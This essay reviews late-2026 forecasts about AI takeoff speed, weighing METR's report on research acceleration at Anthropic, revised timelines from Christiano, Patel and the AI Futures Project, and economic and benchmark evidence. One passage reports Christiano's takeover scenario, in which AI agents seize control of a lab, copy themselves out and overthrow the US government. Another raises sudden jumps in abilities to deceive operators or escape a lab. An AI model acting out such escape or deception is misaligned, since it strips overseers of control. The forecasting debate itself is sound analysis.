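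GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's AECI is a version of that index. If two models with nearly the same score can differ this much at real work, a doubling in the growth of the score could mean more or less than a doubling in the growth of useful research ability.

METR tested research taste directly in a November update on the abilities most relevant to AI research, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers judged the designs. The researchers didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. Models also did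 worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

But they are getting better at this kind of work. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while models a year earlier had been clearly below it. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on tasks like these to remain hard to establish because scoring them takes expert judgment. So nobody can yet say whether the models' research taste is improving as fast as their coding.

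In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam (2026) argues that tasks that are easy to score have misled forecasters. He compared the length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time, as implied by benchmarks, with the length OpenAI and Google measured internally. For the same models, the benchmark figure was 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. Real requests can be vague or impossible, which would explain some of the gap. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmarks would predict. The slower growth is harder to dismiss, though the data cover only four months and don't include Anthropic.

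### Acceleration and a self-sustaining loop

A lab that works twice as fast because of AI has not necessarily started a runaway loop. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) divides this loop into three stages and discusses what METR reported about each.

The first stage is how much research labour a lab gains from a better model, which Davidson now thinks is much more than he had believed. The second is how much that labour achieves without more chips. He argues that the report rules out the strictest version of the compute bottleneck, because progress doubled while only labour was growing faster. But chips could still become the limit later. The third is how much better the models get for a given amount of research, which he thinks is only a little more than he had assumed.

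Davidson's case on the second stage relies on the premise that Tadepalli disputes. If Anthropic also gave its researchers many more chips, the doubling doesn't show that labour can speed up progress by itself. METR reported seeing no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. Davidson also points out that anyone who doubts that AI caused the acceleration has to explain it some other way. If better training methods caused it, research yields more than people thought, which also makes runaway progress more likely.

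Overall, he made a "moderate" update towards an intelligence explosion and a strong one towards earlier full automation. He still thinks progress may or may not accelerate after that.

The new figures can also be used in Cunningham and colleagues' test, under which the loop needs each extra point on the index to make AI research at least 15% more productive. Suppose the productivity gain that Anthropic's researchers got from AI grew from nothing to Cotra's 10x over a year in which AECI rose 29 points. Each point then raised productivity by about 8% (10^(1/29) = 1.08), or 9% using the 12x that staff report. Even with gains this large, the effect per point is only a little over half of what the loop would need. This result could be wrong by a good deal, because the two indexes may not use quite the same scale and the 15% is itself an estimate. It is also an average for the year, and the effect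 may have been stronger towards the end.

If METR is right, one leading lab has reached roughly the first of the doublings in research speed that Christiano described in 2021. A second doubling within about six months, without a matching rise in chips, would be much better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than anything published by early December 2026. Outsiders would need to know how many chips the lab gave to research to recognise such a doubling, and neither Anthropic nor METR has published that figure.

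## Forecasts revised in October and November 2026

METR published its findings about Anthropic on 5 November 2026. Within two weeks, several prominent forecasters had moved their predicted dates earlier, including Christiano, whose 2018 essay is still the main defence of a continuous takeoff.

### Christiano's one-in-three chance

Christiano gave the Hinton Lectures, an annual series in Toronto, on three consecutive nights from 9 November. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, quotes the opening of the first lecture, in which Christiano called an AI takeover within three years a high risk. By takeover, he meant a world in which AI systems are in charge and a person has no more chance of stopping them than a lone citizen has of stopping the US military. He thought a takeover in that period was "something like a coin flip" if companies kept developing AI as fast as possible. He said much of the risk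 was more than a year away, but that the previous three to six months had alarmed people who follow the field closely.

In an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) published as *Paul Christiano* on 16 November, Christiano put the risk of a takeover within a year nearer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers raced ahead without precautions. He also saw "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if nobody slowed down. Patel's summary describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government, a phrase Christiano used when he said it was urgent to find out whether such AI was three, six or 12 months away. The 10% and one-in-three figures aren't directly comparable, because only the second assumes that nobody slows down.

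Christiano had just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, and he sits on its safety committee. According to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026), he said he was speaking as a private citizen, not for the board. He wanted labs to stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft. That would set OpenAI back considerably, which makes it less likely that he was exaggerating what its technology can do to help the company. He said that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got into the systems of both OpenAI and Anthropic, with enough access to copy most of their algorithmic work. Fixing this would take months, possibly six to 12. He admitted that few people shared his view.

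His scenario starts with the automation of AI research. He told his Toronto audience that AI itself would speed up progress (Nichols, 2026, *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says*). In the interview he said automation rapidly increases the amount and quality of the labour that goes into AI research. *Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises how a swarm of AI agents inside a lab could then gain effective control of the company and copy itself out. Billions of copies, by then superhumanly capable, could take over the internet's infrastructure and then overthrow the US government.

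Patel adds that Christiano gives each current method, on its own, at most even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope is that AIs will solve the problem themselves during the intelligence explosion, which is roughly what OpenAI planned in 2023.

Yudkowsky imagined a leading project that nobody could catch, but Christiano fears that an adversary could steal the leader's models or methods partway through and race ahead with them. If that happened, a lab that saw its models going wrong would gain little by stopping, because someone else would carry on.

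### A concession or a short continuous takeoff?

Some of this supports the fast-takeoff camp. If superintelligence arrives by November 2027, it will come little more than a year after OpenAI reported agents that needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed. That is well within the range of hours to a few years that Yudkowsky gave in 2021. World output could hardly double over four years before then, so the takeoff would be fast by Christiano's test, unless the economy took years to respond to superintelligence. His forecast also fits a second-hand report from the spring that he put the chance of a slow takeoff, by that test, at only 40%.

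In 2018, Christiano gave odds of about one in three to a fast takeoff at any date. He now gives the same odds to superintelligence within twelve months, which is a much bolder claim.

But Christiano hasn't adopted Yudkowsky's explanation of why takeoff would be fast. He still describes AI speeding up AI research more and more as it takes over the work, as he did in 2018. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano says there is very little chance that the transition will look smooth, but this doesn't require him to expect a sudden threshold in the technology.

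Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed about warning signs. In the first lecture, Christiano said the field had seen roughly what one might expect shortly before something very bad. Yudkowsky thought in 2021 that there might be no such signs. But Christiano had expected signs that nobody could overlook, with the economy already growing several times faster than usual. According to Constantin, in November he pointed to hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and to METR's finding about Anthropic. Specialists noticed these things, but most people could easily have missed them.

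Christiano now fears what is best described as a short continuous takeoff. He has conceded a good deal about how long takeoff might last and how much the economy would change beforehand, but not about how AI would progress.

OpenAI's targets probably had little to do with this revision. Both reasons Constantin reports are results that came after the targets. The targets would also have suggested a later date for superintelligence than November 2027, because OpenAI doesn't aim to have even an automated researcher until four months after that.

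### Patel's argument from mathematics

Patel had changed his own mind a few days before the interview came out. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) says that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. By 13 November he thought AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030, and thought 2027 was plausible.

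Patel had argued for the previous year and a half that AI models lacked a basic ability to learn on the job, and he still thinks so. He revised his forecast because of how fast AI had advanced in mathematics, from failing to add four-digit numbers reliably in 2023 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI was starting to automate proof but showed very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening new fields. Patel replied that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either.

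He thinks this weakness will matter even less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand things, so inventing topology was worth more than settling any number of obscure conjectures. AI labs want to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter, and they don't much care why. Answering thousands of small, well-defined questions would therefore be enormously valuable to them.

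Patel's main example is the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas thinks someone could have invented it two years earlier, because researchers already knew its central idea, attention. Patel concludes that much progress in AI comes from persistence and from connecting existing ideas, which is what current AI does best.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how hard it is to check an answer. A computer can easily check a formal proof, but a lab has to train a model with a new training method to find out whether it works. The transformer is an awkward example for Patel because it is also Davidson and Tillman's example of an idea that small experiments can miss. Patel may be right that the idea was easy to find, but someone would also have had to recognise how good it was.

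Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up research. The labs' targets may have influenced him indirectly here, though he relies on the labs' measurements rather than the dates they promised. One of his figures comes from OpenAI's report on its intern, which showed the heaviest users' daily spending on agents rising about sevenfold over the summer. He also cites METR's finding and a September report from Anthropic that Claude led more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

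Narayanan had warned against reading too much into Anthropic's chart. Its highest level of automation, which he takes to mean full autonomy on a task, was still at 0%. He also described what he calls the "production-progress paradox", in which individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has, by most measures, slowed down. AI could make this worse, because researchers who consult similar models will tend to have similar ideas. He thought it was probably too early to know whether labs that hand their research to AI will have this problem.

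### Patel's replies to objections

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) answered readers on 24 November, including one who uses AI at work every day and said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that current models are worse than people at almost everything. He said GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't edit his videos. But his argument only requires AI to be good at machine learning research. He expects such an AI to make as much progress in one year as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6, producing a system with the general abilities that today's models lack.

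GPT-3 came out in 2020, so Patel is predicting about six years of progress in one. Forethought considered three years' worth probable and ten plausible but unlikely. Patel's figure is therefore ambitious, but within the range that modellers take seriously.

Another reader, Cindy Wu, said Patel had skipped the hard part, which is turning a fuzzy idea like "general intelligence" into a score that an AI can't game. Somebody has to do that before an AI can improve the score, and she thinks it is most of the work of building AGI. Patel replied that good measures already exist. Developers can test how well a model predicts text kept out of its training, how fast it masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 can work out general relativity. He added that improvements in AI tend to carry over from one field to another. Researchers invented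 the transformer for translation and first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems.

His first measure is easy to use, but it is open to Gwern's objection about GPT-3, that nobody could tell from the prediction score when a model would stop being a toy. The relativity test is much closer to what people care about, but a model either passes it or doesn't, so it gives an automated lab little help in choosing between two slightly different training methods. Patel has shown that people could recognise a general AI once they had one, but Wu's objection still has some force because a lab also needs scores it can use to choose its next small change.

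Wu also thought Patel was too quick to assume that AI would produce its own training data. Patel had spent tens of thousands of dollars, or perhaps $100,000, on computing for a study of this. He and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared public training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026 and found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining than better designs did. The data had improved mainly because people found better ways to filter it and to generate synthetic text. Machine learning researchers do that work without being experts in anything else, so Patel sees no reason why an automated researcher couldn't do it too. This is a good answer for pretraining, but it doesn't cover the data that labs buy from doctors, lawyers and other specialists for later stages of training.

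### The AI Futures Project moves to 2027

The AI Futures Project changed its forecast on 10 November, five days after METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) started from METR's estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic had doubled and that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times its historical pace (2 to the power of 0.8 gives the same figure). Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November.

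All the authors now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, assuming labs didn't deliberately slow down much. They define this roughly as the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

Kokotajlo had been moving his forecasts earlier all year. In April he moved his median date for Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because METR's task lengths were doubling faster than he had assumed and Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*). By August he had moved it to November 2027 (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*).

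Lifland changed his mind far more abruptly. In August his median for Automated Coder was January 2030, and he gave a one-in-ten chance that it would arrive after October 2070. Twelve weeks later he thought a Superhuman AI Researcher, a harder milestone, would probably arrive by January 2028.

The group said METR's report was the biggest single reason for the change. The group also extrapolated from the new data in several ways, none of which used OpenAI's targets.

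| Method | What it assumes | When a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI's taste keeps improving at the recent rate | July or September 2027 |
| Speedup reported by staff | The speedup keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation at Anthropic | The share of research tasks at each level of automation keeps changing as it has | Late 2027 |
| Speedup per point on the Epoch index | Each point adds more than the last, and this effect keeps growing | July or December 2027 |
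| The group's full simulation | AI speeds up progress by 1.7x in November 2026 and then by more | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because several of the methods depend on the same company's data. The simulation also depends entirely on METR's estimate of how much AI had sped up progress. To get February 2027, the forecasters kept only the runs that roughly matched that estimate, which were very unlikely under the model. A mismatch that large could mean that the model or the measurement is wrong. If Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, the speedup from AI is nearer 1.4x. The group also used a simple model of Davidson's in which superintelligence arrives in about a year, but that model assumes a runaway loop, so it can't be evidence that there will be one.

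The forecasters said they had written the post quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions. They had looked into why their old model was so wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

They also calculated that AI's effect on progress, which in February had been the scenario's weakest prediction, was running five months ahead of *AI 2027*. That result depends on how one converts between overall progress and the scenario's figures, which cover only algorithms. If algorithms supply half of AI progress, a 1.7x overall speedup means algorithms improve 2.4 times as fast. The scenario has 1.5x in early 2026 and 3x in January 2027, so by this rougher calculation AI's effect was about on schedule.

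Zvi Mowshowitz thought the forecasters were moving in the right direction but should have done so months earlier. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he asked why anyone needed a few people from METR to confirm what Anthropic and OpenAI had already said about their own pace. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%, and worried that some people were treating a possibility as the baseline.

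His complaint is fair when applied to people who had ignored the labs. But the labs have commercial reasons to make their progress sound fast, and OpenAI's report gave no figure for the overall speedup. An estimate from outsiders who had spent eleven weeks inside a lab was new evidence, and it was reasonable to give it more weight than the labs' announcements.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

On 27 November Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel's introduction gives Erdil's estimate as about 20%, but in the conversation Erdil said 10 to 20% over the next three years.

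Erdil said the difference depended on how likely one thinks a "software-only singularity" is, meaning a runaway loop in a lab that gets no more chips. An explosion requires the loop to continue through many tenfold improvements, fitting something like ten years of progress into six months. Erdil thought the evidence was too weak to give that a high probability.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that a lab would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought progress would then probably speed up a great deal, although he was less sure how much. Once that happened, he expected the known weaknesses of current AI, such as needing a lot of data to learn something, to disappear fairly quickly.

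In the models' terms, Erdil doubts that r stays high for long enough. He can accept that AI is speeding up research, and Kokotajlo's argument doesn't require a sudden threshold of the kind Yudkowsky described. They disagree about how strong the feedback loop is and how far it goes, which someone could in principle measure. Either could be right whether or not OpenAI meets its March 2028 date.

Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. That leaves many years for the more gradual change Christiano described in 2018, with AI remaking one industry after another. For 2027, Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop, and control robots well enough to fold laundry at about human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. The two agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely, and that even Erdil's was high enough for the world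 to need a plan.

### The sceptics

The most detailed sceptical case came before METR's report. On 27 September, Naam (2026) argued in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He accepts that AI is already helping to improve AI, and expects incredibly fast progress by the standards of almost any other technology. But he thinks, based on the data, that even fully autonomous self-improvement would not run away.

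He argued that OpenAI's agents could automate only short pieces of research, and that each gain in AI's ability should produce a smaller speedup than the last. Ideas get harder to find, so labs need exponentially more money and chips to keep up the same pace. They might also need better AI just to maintain that pace. If so, AI could take over more and more of the research without progress speeding up. He also saw no sign that progress was accelerating.

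Naam's range corresponds to 10 to 20% of the strength the loop needed to sustain itself, much lower than Cunningham and colleagues' estimate of about 60%. The two estimates may use slightly different definitions of the loop's strength, but both put it too low for the loop to sustain itself in 2026. They differ over how much stronger the loop would have to get, which matters a lot if it is strengthening quickly.

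Naam's claim that progress wasn't accelerating is now the weakest part of his case, because less than six weeks after his article, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled. His other arguments don't depend on that claim. *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026) reports that in mid-November the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas accepted that progress had sped up but still doubted that an explosion was likely. They found that each further unit of progress had cost more than the one before, and that ideas in AI research were probably getting harder to find. If the acceleration came from ever larger budgets, it will last only as long as the budgets keep growing.

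Naam said he could be wrong, because forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. An October review of 18 months of predictions, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), supports that claim. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, as did Todd. The heads of AI companies were almost the only people who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. Someone who expected what they predicted for the next six months to happen in six to 18 months would have done well.

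Todd's rule, a rough way to discount a lab's target, multiplies the planned time by one to three. OpenAI allowed itself 29 months for the automated researcher, so the rule puts its arrival between March 2028 and early 2033. The later end may be too pessimistic, because the rule is based on much shorter predictions and OpenAI says its intern arrived on time. But even someone impressed by the labs' record would have little reason, on that basis alone, to expect the researcher before its deadline. By November, Christiano, Patel and Kokotajlo all thought such an early arrival quite possible because of the newer evidence.

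Noah Smith, the economics writer who published Naam's article on his blog, said in September that he was agnostic about an intelligence explosion. By 20 November he doubted that the explosion was the right thing to argue about. He had already written in his introduction to Naam's article that AI was improving so fast that the AI of 2040 would look "godlike" with or without an explosion.

Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, divides the outlook of people who expect superintelligence soon into separate claims: that AI will soon automate AI research and speed it up dramatically, that this will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterwards. Each combines a view about where AI is heading with a view about how fast it will get there. Smith largely accepts the direction and thinks the speed matters less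 than people suppose.

AI doesn't have to improve explosively to become dangerous, but a date of 2040 rather than 2027 would give people thirteen more years to test weaker systems, pass laws and improve the labs' security. Christiano estimates that the security work alone could take up to a year, which is as long as he thinks the labs may have.

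## The two camps' other predictions checked against late 2026

Nobody can check these forecasts before 2027, but both camps also made predictions about the years leading up to superintelligence. By December 2026, there was evidence on several of those predictions.

### World output

Takeoff is slow by Christiano's test if world output doubles over four years before it doubles in one year. The four-year doubling requires growth of 19% a year, and if it began in January 2027, it would end in December 2030.

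The test only makes sense if the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling begins. If the two periods could overlap, almost any explosion would count as slow. For example, output that grows 3% a year for three years and then doubles in the fourth has grown 2.19-fold over all four years. Under this rule, a four-year doubling that ends in December 2030 passes only if no one-year doubling starts before 2031.

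The four years can include years that have already passed, but growth in the remaining years then has to be faster to make up for them. The table assumes 3% growth up to the end of 2026.

| Four-year period | Growth needed from 2027 to double output |
|---|---|
| January 2024 to December 2027 | 83% in 2027 |
| January 2025 to December 2028 | 37% a year for two years |
| January 2026 to December 2029 | 25% a year for three years |
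| January 2027 to December 2030 | 19% a year for four years |

In practice the growth rate would probably climb. If it doubled every year, to 6% in 2027 and then 12%, 24% and 48%, output would more than double by the end of 2030. The first one-year doubling would start early in 2031, so takeoff would narrowly count as slow. If the growth rate tripled every year, to 9%, 27% and 81%, a one-year doubling would start in 2029, before any four-year doubling was complete, and takeoff would count as fast. So takeoff counts as fast roughly when the growth rate, once it starts climbing, more than doubles each year.

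Superintelligence by 2028 wouldn't settle whether takeoff was slow or fast. Suppose it arrives at the end of 2027 but has to wait for factories and permits, and the world economy grows 10% in 2028, then 20%, 30% and 40% in the next three years. Output more than doubles by the end of 2031, so takeoff counts as slow, even if the AI went from human level to far beyond it in a month. If the same AI fills the world with robot factories by 2029, takeoff counts as fast. The outcome Yudkowsky expects hardly fits this test. In his 2021 exchange with Christiano, he was happy to predict that no four-year doubling would come before a one-year doubling, provided that an AI consuming the solar system within days counted as a one-year doubling.

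World growth of about 3% fits Yudkowsky's view that output stays on trend until an AI is powerful enough to break the trend. But Christiano would also expect 3% if superintelligence were still many years off. If it arrives by the end of 2028, the economy has two years to become as crazy as he expected, and would have to grow 37% in each of them for output to double over the four years ending then. Growth of 3% is therefore moderate evidence for the fast-takeoff camp if the short timelines forecast in November 2026 are right, and almost none if they are wrong.

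### Revenue, spending and jobs

AI revenue fits Christiano's view better. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, a rate of $68 billion a year. That was twelve times the $1.4 billion it took in a year earlier. OpenAI was already at about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025, so the two companies together were probably near $100 billion a year, the level at which Christiano thought the odds on slow takeoff should triple.

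Yudkowsky's model more or less ruled out revenue in the trillions, so the harder test is still ahead. Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but 47% a quarter would still multiply revenue by 4.7 in a year and bring Anthropic alone to $1 trillion a year around the middle of 2028. Few companies keep growing that fast, but the test could come within a couple of years.

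These sums are still small compared with the world economy, which produces more than $100 trillion a year. Anthropic's revenue is less than 0.1% of that. Raising world growth from 3% to 19% would take at least $16 trillion of extra output in the first year.

Christiano also expected the companies that built transformative AI to make enormous profits on the way to superintelligence. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Much of the profit has gone to the chip company Nvidia, which earned $65.3 billion in its latest quarter, according to Xinhua.

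Chip prices may give an earlier sign of takeoff than world output. In *Import AI 467*, Clark cites Patel's calculation that one H100, a common AI chip, should rent for over $250,000 a year if it could run the equivalent of a human software engineer. That is about 15 times what it cost to rent in the summer of 2026, so buyers clearly didn't yet think one chip could replace an engineer. If it could, rents might rise within weeks, because buyers can bid more for chips without waiting for new factories or laws.

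Capital spending also favours the continuous-takeoff camp. Christiano had expected hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and plausibly trillions, to go into AI beforehand. Fortune reported in October that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend up to $740 billion in 2026, compared with about $410 billion in 2025 according to Tom's Hardware. Another 80% rise would take them past $1.3 trillion in 2027. However, some of the money pays for warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, and falling share prices could make investors less willing to fund the rest.

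The US job market looks much more ordinary. Unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026 and payrolls shrank by 6,000, according to HRD America. In figures Fortune published in December, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies attributed to AI. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with some 160 million jobs. Goldman also estimated that construction employment tied to data centres was 319,000 jobs above trend, so AI may so far have created more construction jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

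Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young* (2026) that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. That is a large effect on one group, but life in general did not yet feel crazy. The evidence on jobs slightly favours Yudkowsky, who thought law and custom would keep AI out of much of the economy until the end, but it is weak because companies often take years to reorganise around a new technology, whatever kind of takeoff follows.

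### A straight line with two steps in it

The continuous-takeoff camp can cite the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI built from nearly 40 benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 on the index, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI found that the record score rose in a nearly straight line from September 2024 to June 2026, at 14 points a year. Scores for models without reasoning had risen by 6 points a year.

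The change of slope began with a small jump in September 2024, when OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the first reasoning models, scored 136.6. That was about four points above the trend for earlier models, equal to eight months of progress at the old pace.

Claude Fable 5.2 made another jump on 9 November 2026, scoring 174, which Globaia, a website that charts Epoch's data, now lists as the frontier score. Epoch's trend implied a record of about 168 that week, with a 90% range from 164.5 to 174.1, so the score was six points above trend, or about five months early. If the trend hadn't changed, a record that high would still occur about one time in twenty. But GPT-6.2 Astra, from a different lab, roughly matched it the following week, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Two models aren't enough to tell whether this was a single jump or the start of a steeper trend.

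AI Impacts measured jumps by the years of earlier progress they equaled. Both of these jumps are small by that measure, at well under a year each. The index therefore moderately supports Christiano.

How straight a trend looks depends partly on the scale, though. Epoch AI also tracks METR's time horizon, but explains that it takes the logarithm first because that makes the trend approximately linear. The time horizon itself has been doubling every few months, so on an ordinary graph it curves sharply upward. Epoch AI found that even the logarithm's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

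### Can a smooth index hide abrupt change?

An AI whose error rate falls steadily over two years can still go quite suddenly from useless to reliable on a long job. Suppose a job takes 100 steps and one mistake ruins it. An AI that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes the job 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it finishes 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it finishes 90% of the time.

An experiment with a robot shows a change of this kind. Clark writes that in August 2025 Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4.1 to make a four-legged robot do a series of tasks. The model couldn't do any of them alone, and people working with it took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all but one of the tasks by itself in under ten minutes. The index rose by 11.5 points between those two models, which was somewhat faster than trend but gave no sign that an ability had gone from zero to almost complete. Anthropic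 said it had made no concerted effort to improve Claude's robotics. Because there were only two tests, nine months apart, it's impossible to tell how sudden the change was.

Programming, which labs work hard to improve, has advanced more gradually. In July 2026 Epoch and METR released MirrorCode, a test in which a model must rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Models had reproduced 17 of the 25 programs perfectly at least once. Epoch and METR estimated that the best models of a year earlier would have scored about 30% and rebuilt only simpler programs, such as a calendar utility.

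Christiano's theory predicts this difference, so the robot result doesn't refute him. In "Takeoff speeds" he wrote that features of a technology that nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time", and that usefulness would improve smoothly because people would be working on it. But his theory offers little comfort, because it implies that abilities nobody is paying to improve, such as deceiving operators or escaping from a lab, could jump.

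Fable 5.2 was a mixed case, because most users could have missed a jump that mattered a great deal to a few specialists. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, found it no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most everyday purposes, and slightly worse at editing. Scores on some benchmarks barely changed, but others rose a lot, including the Remote Labor Index, which convinced him that the model could do important tasks that had been impossible before. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists software migrations that engineers couldn't otherwise have done and a formal version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, finished in 30 hours.

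AI models' hacking ability also jumped, but moderately. When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it cited a leap in the model's ability to attack software. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) and found a real jump in exploiting software flaws, about seven months ahead of trend, but the practical gain in finding flaws was unclear. Seven months matters a lot to a hospital that has to patch its computers, but it is far short of the leap past all rivals that Yudkowsky described.

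### Mathematics

Mathematics gives the fast-takeoff camp its best evidence of abrupt change. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than 32 from 1992 to 2025, and never more than four in a year. By AI Impacts' measure, AI produced more than three decades of progress in half a year.

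OpenAI released the largest batch, 722 papers on 372 open problems, on 6 October 2026. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the papers fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so it made some progress on about one in eleven. The average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which they price very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model wasn't mainly searching for cases that break a conjecture.

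OpenAI published everything at once, which made the change look more sudden than it was. AI had reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, and in the summer of 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten open problems. Progress did build up, as Christiano would expect, but the last part of the buildup took only a few months.

The Riemann hypothesis (RH), arguably the most famous open problem in mathematics, was proved in two steps. The hypothesis is that, apart from some trivial ones, the zeros of a certain function all lie on one line. These zeros govern how the primes are spaced. Mathematicians had only ruled out zeros in a sliver at each edge of a strip around that line, and the slivers narrow farther along the strip. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled out zeros in a fixed eighth of the strip's width on each side. The mathematician Frank Calegari, whom Leech and colleagues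 quote, called this an intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved without also getting RH". On 20 November Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with internal Claude models, proved the whole hypothesis.

A weaker result came first, even where an expert had expected none. But it came only six and a half weeks before the stronger one, which was hardly enough time for people to learn from it.

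The ideas were often less new than the results. According to Leech and colleagues, the October paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Roman Sauer, one of the mathematicians in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two completely different problems. The October paper is a good example of Yudkowsky's 2021 claim that a precursor can have 95% of the technology and almost none of the impact. Mathematicians already had both methods, but they couldn't clear a fixed strip of any width without a way to combine them.

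Christiano can partly defend himself as he did over Go, by arguing that almost nobody pays for proofs of famous conjectures. That defence is weaker here because the leading labs have put a lot of effort into mathematical reasoning since 2024.

The economic effect has so far been close to zero. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, though he had no doubt that some of the ideas would eventually have practical value. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that world output is a poor guide to what AI can do. The mathematics results are strong evidence that an AI ability can change abruptly, but weaker evidence about takeoff, because a takeoff also needs abilities whose output a computer can't check as easily.

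### Whether one lab is pulling ahead

Yudkowsky expected the first project to cross the threshold to leave the rest behind. No project had publicly done so by December 2026. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on Epoch's index, and Globaia counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The two steps towards the Riemann hypothesis came from different companies.

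The race was just as close in the summer. In Epoch's data from 1 September, the four best models, two from each of those companies, were within 1.5 points of one another, which is equivalent to about five weeks of progress. The best models from Google, xAI and Meta were five to seven points behind the leader, or roughly five or six months of progress.

The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, come from China. For each of three dates, the table lists the top Chinese model on Epoch's index and the earliest record-holder with a higher score.

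| Top Chinese model | Score | First record-holder to beat that score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
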